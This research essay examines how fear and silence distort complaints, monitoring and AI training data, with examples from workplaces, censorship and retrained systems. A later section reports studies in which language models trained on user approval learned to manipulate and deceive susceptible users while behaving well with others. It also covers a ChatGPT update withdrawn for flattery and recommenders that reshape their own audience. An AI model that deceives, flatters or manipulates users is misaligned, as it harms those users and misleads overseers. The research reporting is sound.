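As companies adopt AI, more employees check its work, whether or not that is in their job description. *Working with AI* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's model, Claude. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. Faisal (2026) summarises the results in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, writing that automation imposed by management could make staff, including the experts whose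 help the company needed, fear for their jobs, worry about surveillance and resist.

In *Can My Boss See This?*, Heil (2026) quotes a supervisor who began each day with an AI report on the output and errors of a 12-person team, and could ask any of them, "Okay, what happened this hour?" At another company, an AI agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of measures for a dashboard that managers watched. The agent used a two-year-old model, and the managers did not take its scores seriously. One executive worried about a "panopticon effect", named after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anthropic requires employers to disclose such monitoring, and the practices its researchers heard about appeared to comply.

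*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that some employees responded by hiding how much time AI saved them because they expected to be given more work. One executive discovered that staff wanted to spend their ten spare hours a week walking the dog. An expert whose employer wanted help with automation compared cooperating to building their own coffin. The factory workers in Bernstein's study hid their faster methods from managers for similar reasons.

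These employees were hiding AI's successes. The interviews offer only indirect evidence on whether measuring adoption also deters people from reporting AI's failures. Five of the companies had removed employees who firmly resisted AI. A worker who has seen that happen may hesitate to report that the new tool gets invoices wrong, in case the report sounds like resistance. The managers might not want workers to hold back, since the people best placed to find the tool's errors are often the experts most sceptical of it.

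A usage figure would not reveal the problem. An employee who asks for a summary, finds a mistake and asks twice more adds three requests to the total, while a satisfied colleague adds one. Even if the first employee then gives up and writes the summary by hand, the company still records three requests, which look like enthusiasm for the tool.

Measuring how fast people review has a similar effect. One company in the study introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double its reviewers' output. Some reviewers took 2 minutes per document and others took more than 10, and managers considered offering gift cards to encourage faster work. A slow reviewer may be inefficient or may be the only one still reading the documents, and a bonus for speed doesn't distinguish between these cases.

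People do criticise AI at work. Staff at one company told colleagues that they would not read AI-written emails, and a chief investment officer noticed that an AI forecast rested on outdated assumptions. But complaining about a colleague's email is safer than telling an executive that their project has failed, and a chief investment officer has less to fear than a junior analyst. The interviewees were also talking to the company that sells the tool, though anonymously. A better test would set adoption targets for some randomly chosen teams and compare how many known faults the teams with and without targets reported.

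Employers can increasingly read their employees' exchanges with chatbots. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in early November 2026 on a new product for monitoring employees' use of Claude. Workers often tell a chatbot that it is wrong while trying to get it to do something, and those corrections could be useful to an overseer. They may become rarer or politer if employees expect a manager to read them. Heil, who teaches workshops on Microsoft's Copilot, often hears people ask whether their boss can see what they type, and suspects that the uncertainty leads them to choose safer prompts.

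### Outside testers and their accounts

Independent researchers can criticise an AI model without risking a job at the company that made it. But many use the model through an ordinary account, which the company can close. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon or harass a stranger, a tester has to ask it to. The company's software may not be able to distinguish these tests from real misuse, and most terms of service forbid both.

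The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce film stills and copyrighted characters. He opened two more accounts, and Midjourney closed those as well. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the fear of such bans, and of lawsuits, discourages people from testing models or publishing what they find. They asked developers for two commitments:

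- A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued over safety research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly.
- A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension for the same work.

The second is harder to provide, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. They also suggested that a company that suspends a researcher should give reasons and allow an appeal. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. The paper documents researchers' fears and companies' rules, but it could not measure how many tests people decided not to run.

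Laboratories have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on safety, though the promise's scope remained somewhat unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic began inviting selected testers to look for ways around its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. Such programmes pay for criticism, but the company decides who takes part and what they look for.

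The broadest commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models to study serious risks, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy and must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data.

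The code protects evaluators a company has accepted. A researcher who happens to find a fault while using an ordinary account may still lose the account, and whistleblower laws, which mostly protect employees, are unlikely to help.

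## Telling silence from satisfaction

An AI company that receives few fault reports from outside testers may have a sound model or nervous testers, and it can't work out which from the number of reports. Anyone who oversees a system by counting complaints has the same difficulty. If N people are subject to a system, it harms a share h of them, and a share r of those people report it, the number of complaints is

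C = N × h × r.

The overseer usually knows N and C, but not h or r.

| Year | People | Share harmed | Reporting rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 200 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 4% | 5% | 200 |

The number of people harmed has doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but the dashboard shows 200 complaints in both years. The delivery platform's average rating stayed at 4.8 stars for the same reason. The overseer can infer only that the system harmed at least 200 people, and even that assumes every complaint is justified and comes from a different person. The complaints that credit-repair firms file in bulk don't meet that condition.

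Harm and silence can also increase together. If the warehouse assigns more of each worker's hours by reliability score, workers will probably hurry more, and they will have more to lose by filing a hazard report.

### Who is missing from the count

The people with the most to lose from a low score have the strongest reason not to complain, so complaint counts are likely to understate harm to them more than harm to others. Suppose that in the second year 20,000 of the 100,000 people have insecure jobs.

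| Group | People | Harmed | Reporting rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure jobs | 20,000 | 1,600 (8%) | 1.25% | 20 |
| Secure jobs | 80,000 | 2,400 (3%) | 7.5% | 180 |

The total is still 200. The insecure group makes fewer than half as many complaints per person as the secure group, although the system harms people in the insecure group more than two and a half times as often. An overseer who sent help in proportion to complaints would send nine-tenths of it to the secure group.

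Injuries at work show a real difference of this kind, though a smaller one. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, estimated that 22.6 per cent of injuries to Swedish workers in precarious jobs went unreported in 2013, compared with 15.0 per cent among those in standard jobs. They defined precarious jobs by combining measures of insecurity and low income. Both groups reported serious injuries more reliably, but even among workers who ended up in hospital, 7.3 per cent of injuries in precarious jobs went unreported, compared with 2.9 per cent in standard jobs.

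Fear of losing work is a plausible reason for not reporting an injury, and workers in earlier interview studies gave it. But the Swedish data don't include workers' motives, and some workers may have told an employer who failed to report the injury. Fear also doesn't easily explain why people earning more than twice the median income left about as many injuries unreported as the lowest earners. Kreshpaj and colleagues suggest that a minor injury may not stop a well-paid professional from working.

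Some statistical methods can find badly affected groups even when exact reporting rates are unknown. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of reports with its share of the population. If its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and it files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the population average, its members suffer harm at least β/b times as often as the average person. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, for example, the group's risk is at least 40 per cent above average. In data on mortgages and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the reports.

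However, the test flags only groups that are over-represented among the reports. In the example, workers with insecure jobs make up 20 per cent of the people but 10 per cent of the complainers, so the test would miss them. Their true risk is twice the average, but calculating it requires knowing that, when something goes wrong, they are only a quarter as likely as the average person to report it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which considers a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, recommends adjusting for differences in people's readiness to report and seeking out the views of minorities.

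### Repeat reports of the same problem

Cities have a similar problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few fallen trees, or residents who seldom report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved that these explanations cannot be told apart from the first report of each incident alone, and found a way to separate them using duplicate reports.

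Their model assumes that once a problem exists, reports of it arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody knows when the tree fell, but the first report establishes that it is there. From that moment Liu and colleagues count further reports until an inspector visits or a fixed period runs out. The estimate of λ is

further reports ÷ days of waiting,

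added up over many problems. Suppose three fallen branches lie for 10, 20 and 30 days after somebody first reports them, and attract 2, 1 and 3 more reports. That makes 6 reports in 60 days, so λ is 0.1 and a branch typically lies for 10 days before anyone mentions it. The first report doesn't count towards the 6, because every problem on file has one and including it would make residents look quicker than they are.

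Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. This version accounts for the type of problem and the condition of the tree.

| Problem | Estimated wait for first report, Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

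Reporting speed differed threefold between some smaller neighbourhoods. People reported problems faster in denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods, and in those with more graduates. Chicago also had large differences between neighbourhoods, but they were not linked to all the same social factors. In New York, the neighbourhoods that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so that simpler measure would have shown the wrong pattern.

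The city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems in Manhattan within about 2 days of when they occurred, but took up to 14 days in Queens, partly because residents reported them later and partly because inspectors and repair crews took longer to arrive. In response, the parks department began considering whether to send inspectors to areas where people report less, without waiting for reports.

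New York's differences also show that a low reporting rate is not in itself a sign of fear, since nobody loses shifts for reporting a tree. The method would also miss much of what a score conceals, because it needs several people to come across the same problem and report it independently. That works for potholes but not, as Liu and colleagues point out, for bed bugs in a private flat. Only one person may know that a particular score is wrong. Many workers see the understaffed trailers, but they discuss whether to report them, so their reports are not independent. If all of them are too frightened, there is no first report, and the trailers never enter the data.

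### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, a technique for estimating animal populations, gets around the need for repeat reports by using two separate lists of cases. Suppose 60 cases of harm come to light through complaints and an independent audit finds 50, of which 10 are also among the complaints. Complaints therefore caught 10 of the audit's 50 cases, or 20 per cent. If they caught 20 per cent of all cases, the total is

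60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300.

The two lists together contain 100 different cases, which leaves 200 that neither found.

Kreshpaj and colleagues used this method with two lists of injuries. One was Sweden's official register, to which employers must report the injuries their workers tell them about. The other came from an insurance company that workers report to directly. Together the lists held 82,949 injuries, and 31,189 of them were on both.

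The calculation works only if being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Fear can easily break this condition. Suppose the system harmed 600 people, half of whom are too frightened to complain or to speak to an auditor. The other 300 behave as before, so 60 complain, 50 speak to the auditor and 10 do both. The estimate is still 300, half the true number, because it covers only the people who might have turned up on a list.

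Lists can overlap too much for other reasons. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives the example of a death at work in Norway. If the police and labour inspectors know about it, the doctor who signs the death certificate has probably heard that it was work-related, so the death ends up in several registers. Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. For example, a worker whose complaint succeeded may see no point in repeating it to an auditor.

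Researchers cannot directly test whether two lists are independent. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, a study of unregistered deaths, found that two official sources depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that statisticians can check whether any two tend to catch the same cases. A third list doesn't help if the same fear keeps people off all three. An overseer would do better to make the second list from something other than testimony, such as unloading times or medical records.

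### Audits, exit interviews and outside surveys

A random audit avoids the problem of overlap, because the overseer picks cases by lot and examines them whether or not anyone complained. If auditors check 2,000 of the 100,000 people in the first year and find that the system harmed 40, the estimated harm rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6. If they find 80 the next year, it is 4 per cent, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.9. The overseer can then work out the reporting rate from the number of complaints:

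r = C ÷ (N × h) = 200 ÷ (100,000 × 0.04) = 5 per cent.

A smaller audit might not settle the matter. With 400 people a year, the auditors would expect to find 8 cases and then 16, and the two intervals would overlap.

| Method | What it can reveal | How fear can distort it | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | The harm rate, including harm to people who kept quiet | Very little if auditors inspect records or conditions, more if they rely on interviews | Faults that auditors don't know to look for |
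| Exit interview | Faults people kept to themselves, and why | Leavers may still need a reference | People who can't afford to leave |
| Outside survey | Harm, reporting and fear among people still in the system | People may not believe that their answers are confidential | People who don't reply |

An audit of this kind, with independent doctors reviewing a random sample of denials, could have shown how often naviHealth's nH Predict led to wrong denials. But audits are expensive, and they work best for faults that somebody has already described. For example, auditors who check whether staff are missing shifts will not notice how many people are unloading a trailer.

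Exit interviews can fill that gap because a worker who is leaving no longer depends on next month's shifts. The most useful question is whether the person ever saw a hazard and did not report it. But the answers come late and from people who had somewhere else to go. Those people may also be cautious if the next employer can see their score from the old one.

Surveys reach people who are still in the system, and those people are more likely to answer honestly to an outside body with no part in the scoring than to a manager. Asking the same people whether something went wrong and whether they reported it gives a direct estimate of the reporting rate. Respondents still have to trust the outside body, and the gig workers who were reluctant to answer academics' questionnaires evidently didn't trust the academics. Techniques that randomise answers can give respondents more protection.

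Survey results can also change because people become more or less afraid. CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), an interview with a political scientist who studies how communist governments collected information, discusses secret opinion polls in Bulgaria that showed more than 90 per cent of people agreeing with official policy. A former employee of the polling centre told Dimitrov that the staff had warned the leadership this could not be true, and that the leadership knew it. Dimitrov says that polls in Eastern Europe became more accurate in the 1980s as people became less afraid. By the same logic, an employer who made criticism safer might see satisfaction fall in the next survey even though nothing had got worse.

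### Officials who worried when complaints fell

Communist officials trusted complaints more than polls. Someone who writes to ask for a flat or an unpaid pension has no reason to pretend to be content. Dimitrov (2014) argues in *What the Party Wanted to Know* that Bulgaria's leaders used such letters to find failing policies, track corruption and judge how far people trusted them. His evidence includes some 2,000 files from the party's polling centre that scholars had thought lost.

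Complaints fell as the Eastern European governments approached collapse, Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023). He had expected them to rise. Officials took the decline as a sign that people had stopped trusting them. One regional administrator in Bulgaria said that so few complaints meant either that the government had solved everyone's problems or that people no longer trusted it. In China, Xi Zhongxun, the father of Xi Jinping, similarly held that more complaints meant more trust. Dimitrov found that complaints and protests tended to move in opposite directions, because people who gave up on writing to officials protested instead.

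People in Bulgaria seem to have stopped complaining in the late 1980s because they no longer expected it to achieve anything. By Dimitrov's account, the economy was deteriorating and the government had less to give them. Dimitrov also describes them as less afraid than before, so fear does not explain the fall in complaints. Similarly, if a company removed every penalty for reporting hazards but never sent more people to the trailers, workers would probably still stop reporting hazards.

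Complaints do not always fall in a crisis. *But They're Threatening and Cursing Us!* (Vilímek, 2020) found that complaints in Czechoslovakia became more numerous, critical and blunt in the late 1980s. Many people wrote anonymously, and complaining was often their last fairly safe way of defending their interests. So an overseer cannot treat every fall in complaints as bad news and every rise as good. The officials Dimitrov studied had informers, polls and economic figures to compare with the letters, and the combination of fewer complaints and other signs of discontent alarmed them.

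Understanding the silence did not save these governments either. *Vertical Accountability in Communist Regimes*, a 2013 chapter by Dimitrov, describes a similar loss of popular loyalty in Bulgaria and China before 1989. Bulgaria's government then collapsed, while China's survived by using force. Dimitrov thinks the Eastern European governments knew how unpopular they were but could not do anything about it.

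### What to record before a score begins

An overseer who starts collecting figures after introducing a score has nothing to compare them with. Collection should start before the organisation even announces the score, since people may become more careful as soon as they hear about it. The most useful records are:

- the number of complaints per 1,000 people, by subject, seriousness and group, and how many people gave their names
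- the harm rate from a random audit, which makes it possible to calculate the reporting rate
- repeat reports of the same fault, which many offices delete as clutter, with the date of each
- answers to an outside survey on whether people expect a complaint to count against them, and whether they expect it to do any good
- how many people leave, and why
- any change to the complaints form or to the rules on who may use it

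The last item matters because new hurdles, such as the CFPB's identity checks, can reduce complaints as much as fear can. The overseer should also withhold complainants' names from whoever develops the score, because otherwise the baseline could become an input to the score.

Introducing the score first at randomly chosen sites helps to rule out other causes. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers at sites with the score and 10,000 at sites without it, and audits before and after the score's introduction find hazards affecting 500 workers in each group.

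| Sites | Complaints before | Complaints after | Reporting rate before | Reporting rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the score | 100 | 60 | 20% | 12% |
| Without the score | 100 | 90 | 20% | 18% |

Reporting fell by 8 percentage points where the company introduced the score and by 2 where it did not, so the score probably accounts for about 6 points of the fall. Without the audits, a manager could have presented the 40 per cent drop in complaints as proof that the score had made the sites safer.

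Many organisations already use scores and have no such baseline. They could suspend the score at a few randomly chosen sites and see whether reports increase there while audits find no more hazards than before. The increase might take months to appear, because workers would first have to believe that nothing they said during the suspension would be used in a later score.

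## What systems learn when critics fall silent

A manager who suspects that workers are afraid to complain can allow for this when reading the complaint figures, but software that learns from the same figures does so only if its developers build in a correction.

### How silence enters the data

Suppose the warehouse's scheduling software learns crew sizes from past unloadings. Its developers label an unloading as hazardous if anyone filed a hazard report, and as safe otherwise. They refit the model every year, and the software then sends two people instead of four to any trailer with an estimated hazard risk below 5 per cent. The true risk when two people unload a heavy trailer is 12 per cent. The company first tries crews of two on 200 of its 1,000 heavy trailers.

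| Year | Heavy trailers with two people | Hazards | Reporting rate | Reports | Risk the software learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the score | 200 | 24 | 50% | 12 | 6% |
| 2, after the score | 200 | 24 | 25% | 6 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 120 | 25% | 30 | 3% |

After the first year the estimate is above the limit, so the other 800 trailers keep their crews of four. Then the company introduces the reliability score, and half of the people who would have filed a report do not. The estimate falls to 3 per cent, every heavy trailer gets a crew of two, and hazards rise fivefold. The next refit produces 3 per cent again, so the records give the software no reason to restore crews of four.

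An accuracy test would not reveal the error, because the held-out records have the same gaps and a forecast of 3 per cent fits them perfectly. An audit could reveal it by showing that workers report only a quarter of the hazards.

Researchers have studied parts of this loop, from score to retrained model, but nobody seems to have followed all of it in a real workplace. The closest evidence on how fear damages training data comes from studies of censorship.

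### Censors who run short of examples

Chinese social media companies use AI to find politically sensitive posts, and the AI learns what to look for from existing posts. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression undermines this method. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, or disguise it, so the AI has few examples of the criticism it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

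Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes the experiment. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. This let him approximate the methods that real censors use. He found that:

- the AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased
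- its accuracy fell further in political crises, when people began to say what they had been holding back
- feeding it more posts from the censored platform barely helped, even in very large quantities
- feeding it posts from Twitter, where Chinese speakers were discussing similar subjects without censorship, improved it significantly.

A made-up example shows why the source of the data can matter more than the amount. Suppose a model catches 95 per cent of sensitive posts with familiar wording but only 20 per cent of those with unfamiliar wording. In an ordinary week 90 per cent of sensitive posts use familiar wording, but in a crisis only 40 per cent do. Training on more domestic posts might raise the catch rate for familiar wording to 97 per cent, while training on foreign posts might raise the rate for unfamiliar wording to 50 per cent.

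| Training data | Sensitive posts caught in an ordinary week | Caught in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic posts | 88% | 50% |
| Many more domestic posts | 89% | 51% |
| Domestic and foreign posts | 91% | 68% |

Yang's abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size, and Farrell does not give their size either, so it is hard to judge how much a censor loses in practice. Fear may not explain the whole drop during crises. A crisis brings new names, places and slogans, which would make a model trained on older posts less accurate even in a country without censorship. Comparing these results with crises in freer countries would help separate the two causes.

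Data from foreign platforms has limits too. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He cites research in which adding foreign data did not make up for the bias in the censored data. Law advises Chinese critics on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot learn the codes from them.

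Censors also don't rely on AI alone. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms spiked before censors suppressed it, and one user reported that a private joke about immortality had never reached his colleague. According to Law, AI scans posts first and people decide the doubtful cases. People can recognise a new kind of criticism and update the software to detect it, so the software may miss it only briefly during a crisis.

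Speakers often benefit when a censor fails, but the same shortage of examples would hurt an employer who wants to hear criticism. If staff send only polite messages to the personnel department, a model trained on those messages will be poor at recognising a serious complaint. Posts from an anonymous forum such as Reddit might help, as Twitter helped Yang's censor, but strangers there may not describe the same problems as the company's staff.

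### Learning from a censored encyclopedia

Self-censorship and official censorship can also affect systems that have nothing to do with politics. Many language programs start from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia about 16 times larger. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and the company reviews every edit before publishing it.

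For each word t, such as "election", Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words.

They then subtracted the average for Wikipedia from the average for Baidu Baike and divided by the standard deviation. A negative result means Baidu Baike portrayed the subject less favorably. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. They used two sets of positive and negative words. One was based on Communist Party propaganda, which contrasts stability with chaos, and the other consisted of general praise and criticism.

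| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The results for democracy and the Party hold with both sets of words, while those for freedom and collective action hold only with the propaganda words. The last row is odd because dissidents score better in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia on the general words. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about them for the software to form a clear association. Of 18 dissidents, two-thirds had more links from other pages on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

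Yang and Roberts next used both sets of embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, keeping the training headlines and their labels the same. On more than 9,000 test headlines about the politically sensitive subjects, the best program was right 82.8 per cent of the time with Baidu Baike and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have picked the embeddings from the censored encyclopedia.

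But the mistakes differed. Programs that used Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those that used Wikipedia, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One of them marked "Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" negative, though human readers and the Wikipedia version marked it positive. There was no clear difference for surveillance and several other subjects.

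These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of fear, because the encyclopedias have different editors and sizes, and Baidu rejects some entries outright. Yang and Roberts say that censorship probably also affects who becomes an editor and what editors are willing to write, but nobody knows what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain.

Large language models have a related problem because they learn from text across the web, where governments keep publishing when critics are silent. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64 per cent of documents in the Chinese part of a public training dataset contained text that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches were on known government or news sites, so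 a developer who blocked only those sites would miss most of them.

Waight and colleagues tested how scripted news affects a model by further training Llama 2, an open model, on scripted Chinese articles. After 6,400 of these articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Across 37 countries, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This last result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues do not consider any single part of their evidence decisive.

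The problem may be greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored text affects AI that companies build in democracies, and that text from democracies helps censors.

### When badly served people leave

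People who leave a system take their feedback with them, even if they were never afraid to complain. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a system that developers repeatedly retrain on whoever still uses it. The expected number of users from group k in the next round is

λₖ(next) = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ is the group's current number of users, Rₖ is the system's average error for them, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. In each round, the developers choose the settings that minimize the average error across all current users. A shrinking group therefore has less influence on the next version, which serves it worse and drives more of its members away.

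An example adapted from theirs shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a staffing app picks one start time for every shift. Some workers want to start at 7:00 and the others at 9:00. A worker's error is the square of the gap, in hours, between the assigned and preferred start times, and the share who stay is e^(−error). The average of current workers' preferred start times gives the lowest average error. In each round, 1,000 new workers of each kind join. The app begins with 1,800 early starters and 1,400 late starters.

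| Round | Early starters | Late starters | Start time | Early starters who stay | Late starters who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 7:53 | 47% | 28% |
| 5 | 1,998 | 1,335 | 7:48 | 53% | 24% |
| 10 | 2,357 | 1,242 | 7:41 | 62% | 18% |
| 20 | 4,388 | 1,093 | 7:24 | 85% | 8% |

By round 20 the app has 71 per cent more users and its average error has fallen by 35 per cent. It appears to be improving by both measures, but the error for late starters has doubled. If the groups had been exactly equal, the start time would have stayed at 8:00. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this balance is unstable under these assumptions, so any small difference between the groups grows, even one that arises by chance.

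Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. Participants gave feedback on 1,000 trials of the software, each time retyping ten tweets in one of the dialects and saying whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds, because a live experiment would have been too expensive. The participants were imitating users of a dialect and did not really stay or leave, so this is weaker evidence than records from a working product.

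Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a different training method, distributionally robust optimisation. It ignores errors below a certain size and gives extra weight to large ones, so the system cannot do well by neglecting a small group. Developers do not need to know who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete test, this method raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70 to 85 per cent. Users of standard English were slightly less satisfied.

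The method has two weaknesses that matter for scores. People who submit false data can look just like a badly served minority, and the training would then give them extra weight. The method also works only on errors that appear in the data, so late starters who tick "satisfied" to protect next month's shifts would appear to have no error. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions.

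### Better results from different users

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, people leave as a side effect of poor service, but a system could also gain from making them leave. Suppose a news app correctly predicts the clicks of one group of readers 90 per cent of the time and those of another group 60 per cent of the time. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If the less predictable readers leave until they are a fifth of the audience, its accuracy rises to 84 per cent, even though it predicts neither group any better.

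In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a system would learn to influence what it predicts so that its future predictions become easier. In their simplest test, a system had to predict two numbers. The best immediate guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in future. Ordinary training, which corrected only the current error, almost never led to the higher guess.

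The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to make their own future easier scored better, so the method kept and copied them. Nobody had changed the measure of success, and no copy had to plan ahead. With large populations, the programs often learned the higher guess.

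Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its subject, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way showed more change only if they were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

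The simulation cannot show how often real recommenders do this, because Krueger and colleagues built the audience's changes into it. They tested whether the training method made those changes larger. They also tried moving each program between separate environments, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

A company could produce the same effect without sophisticated software. If it tries several versions of its scheduling system and keeps the one with the highest staff satisfaction, it may choose the version that made critics resign. To detect this, it would have to track everyone who was there at the start, including those who left.

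### Training on approval

A system can also improve its results by changing what people say about it. AI developers have long trained chatbots on paid labellers' judgments, but they can also use ratings from ordinary users. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded them for it. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

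A random sample of these conversations would have shown mostly good behaviour, and the susceptible users would have looked like the most satisfied customers. The experiments used simulated users, who may be easier to identify than real ones, and models that are now old. The results show that training on approval can have this effect, but not how common the effect is in products.

In a milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good results from tests with users and went ahead.

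### Surveillance in place of complaints

An overseer who can observe everything might not need complaints. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a loop that runs in the opposite direction to Yang's: a state uses surveillance data to improve its surveillance software, and can then gather more data. Interviewed by Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts gives another reason why a government might learn more from machines. She says that officials who watch the public have interests of their own, and that software could reduce a government's dependence on them.

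The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found evidence that AI and autocratic control can strengthen each other. Parts of China with more unrest later bought more facial-recognition technology for their police and other local agencies, Beraja explains in ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. The technology helped suppress dissent, and government spending on it led to further innovation, according to MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

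This conflicts less with Eddie Yang's results than it might seem. Facial recognition can match a face to a photograph whether or not the person is honest about politics, while software that looks for criticism in posts depends on people having written some. Beraja and colleagues also studied whether the state could control protests, and a government can get better at that without learning anything about the grievances behind them.

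Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make a similar distinction between confirming a known suspect's identity and searching a whole population for unknown threats. The second task leads to what they call the calibration dilemma. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold for action. If the state sets it low, the system catches more real threats but also more innocent people, whose treatment causes resentment, and raising it to spare them means missing threats. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but the state still has to trade one off against the other.

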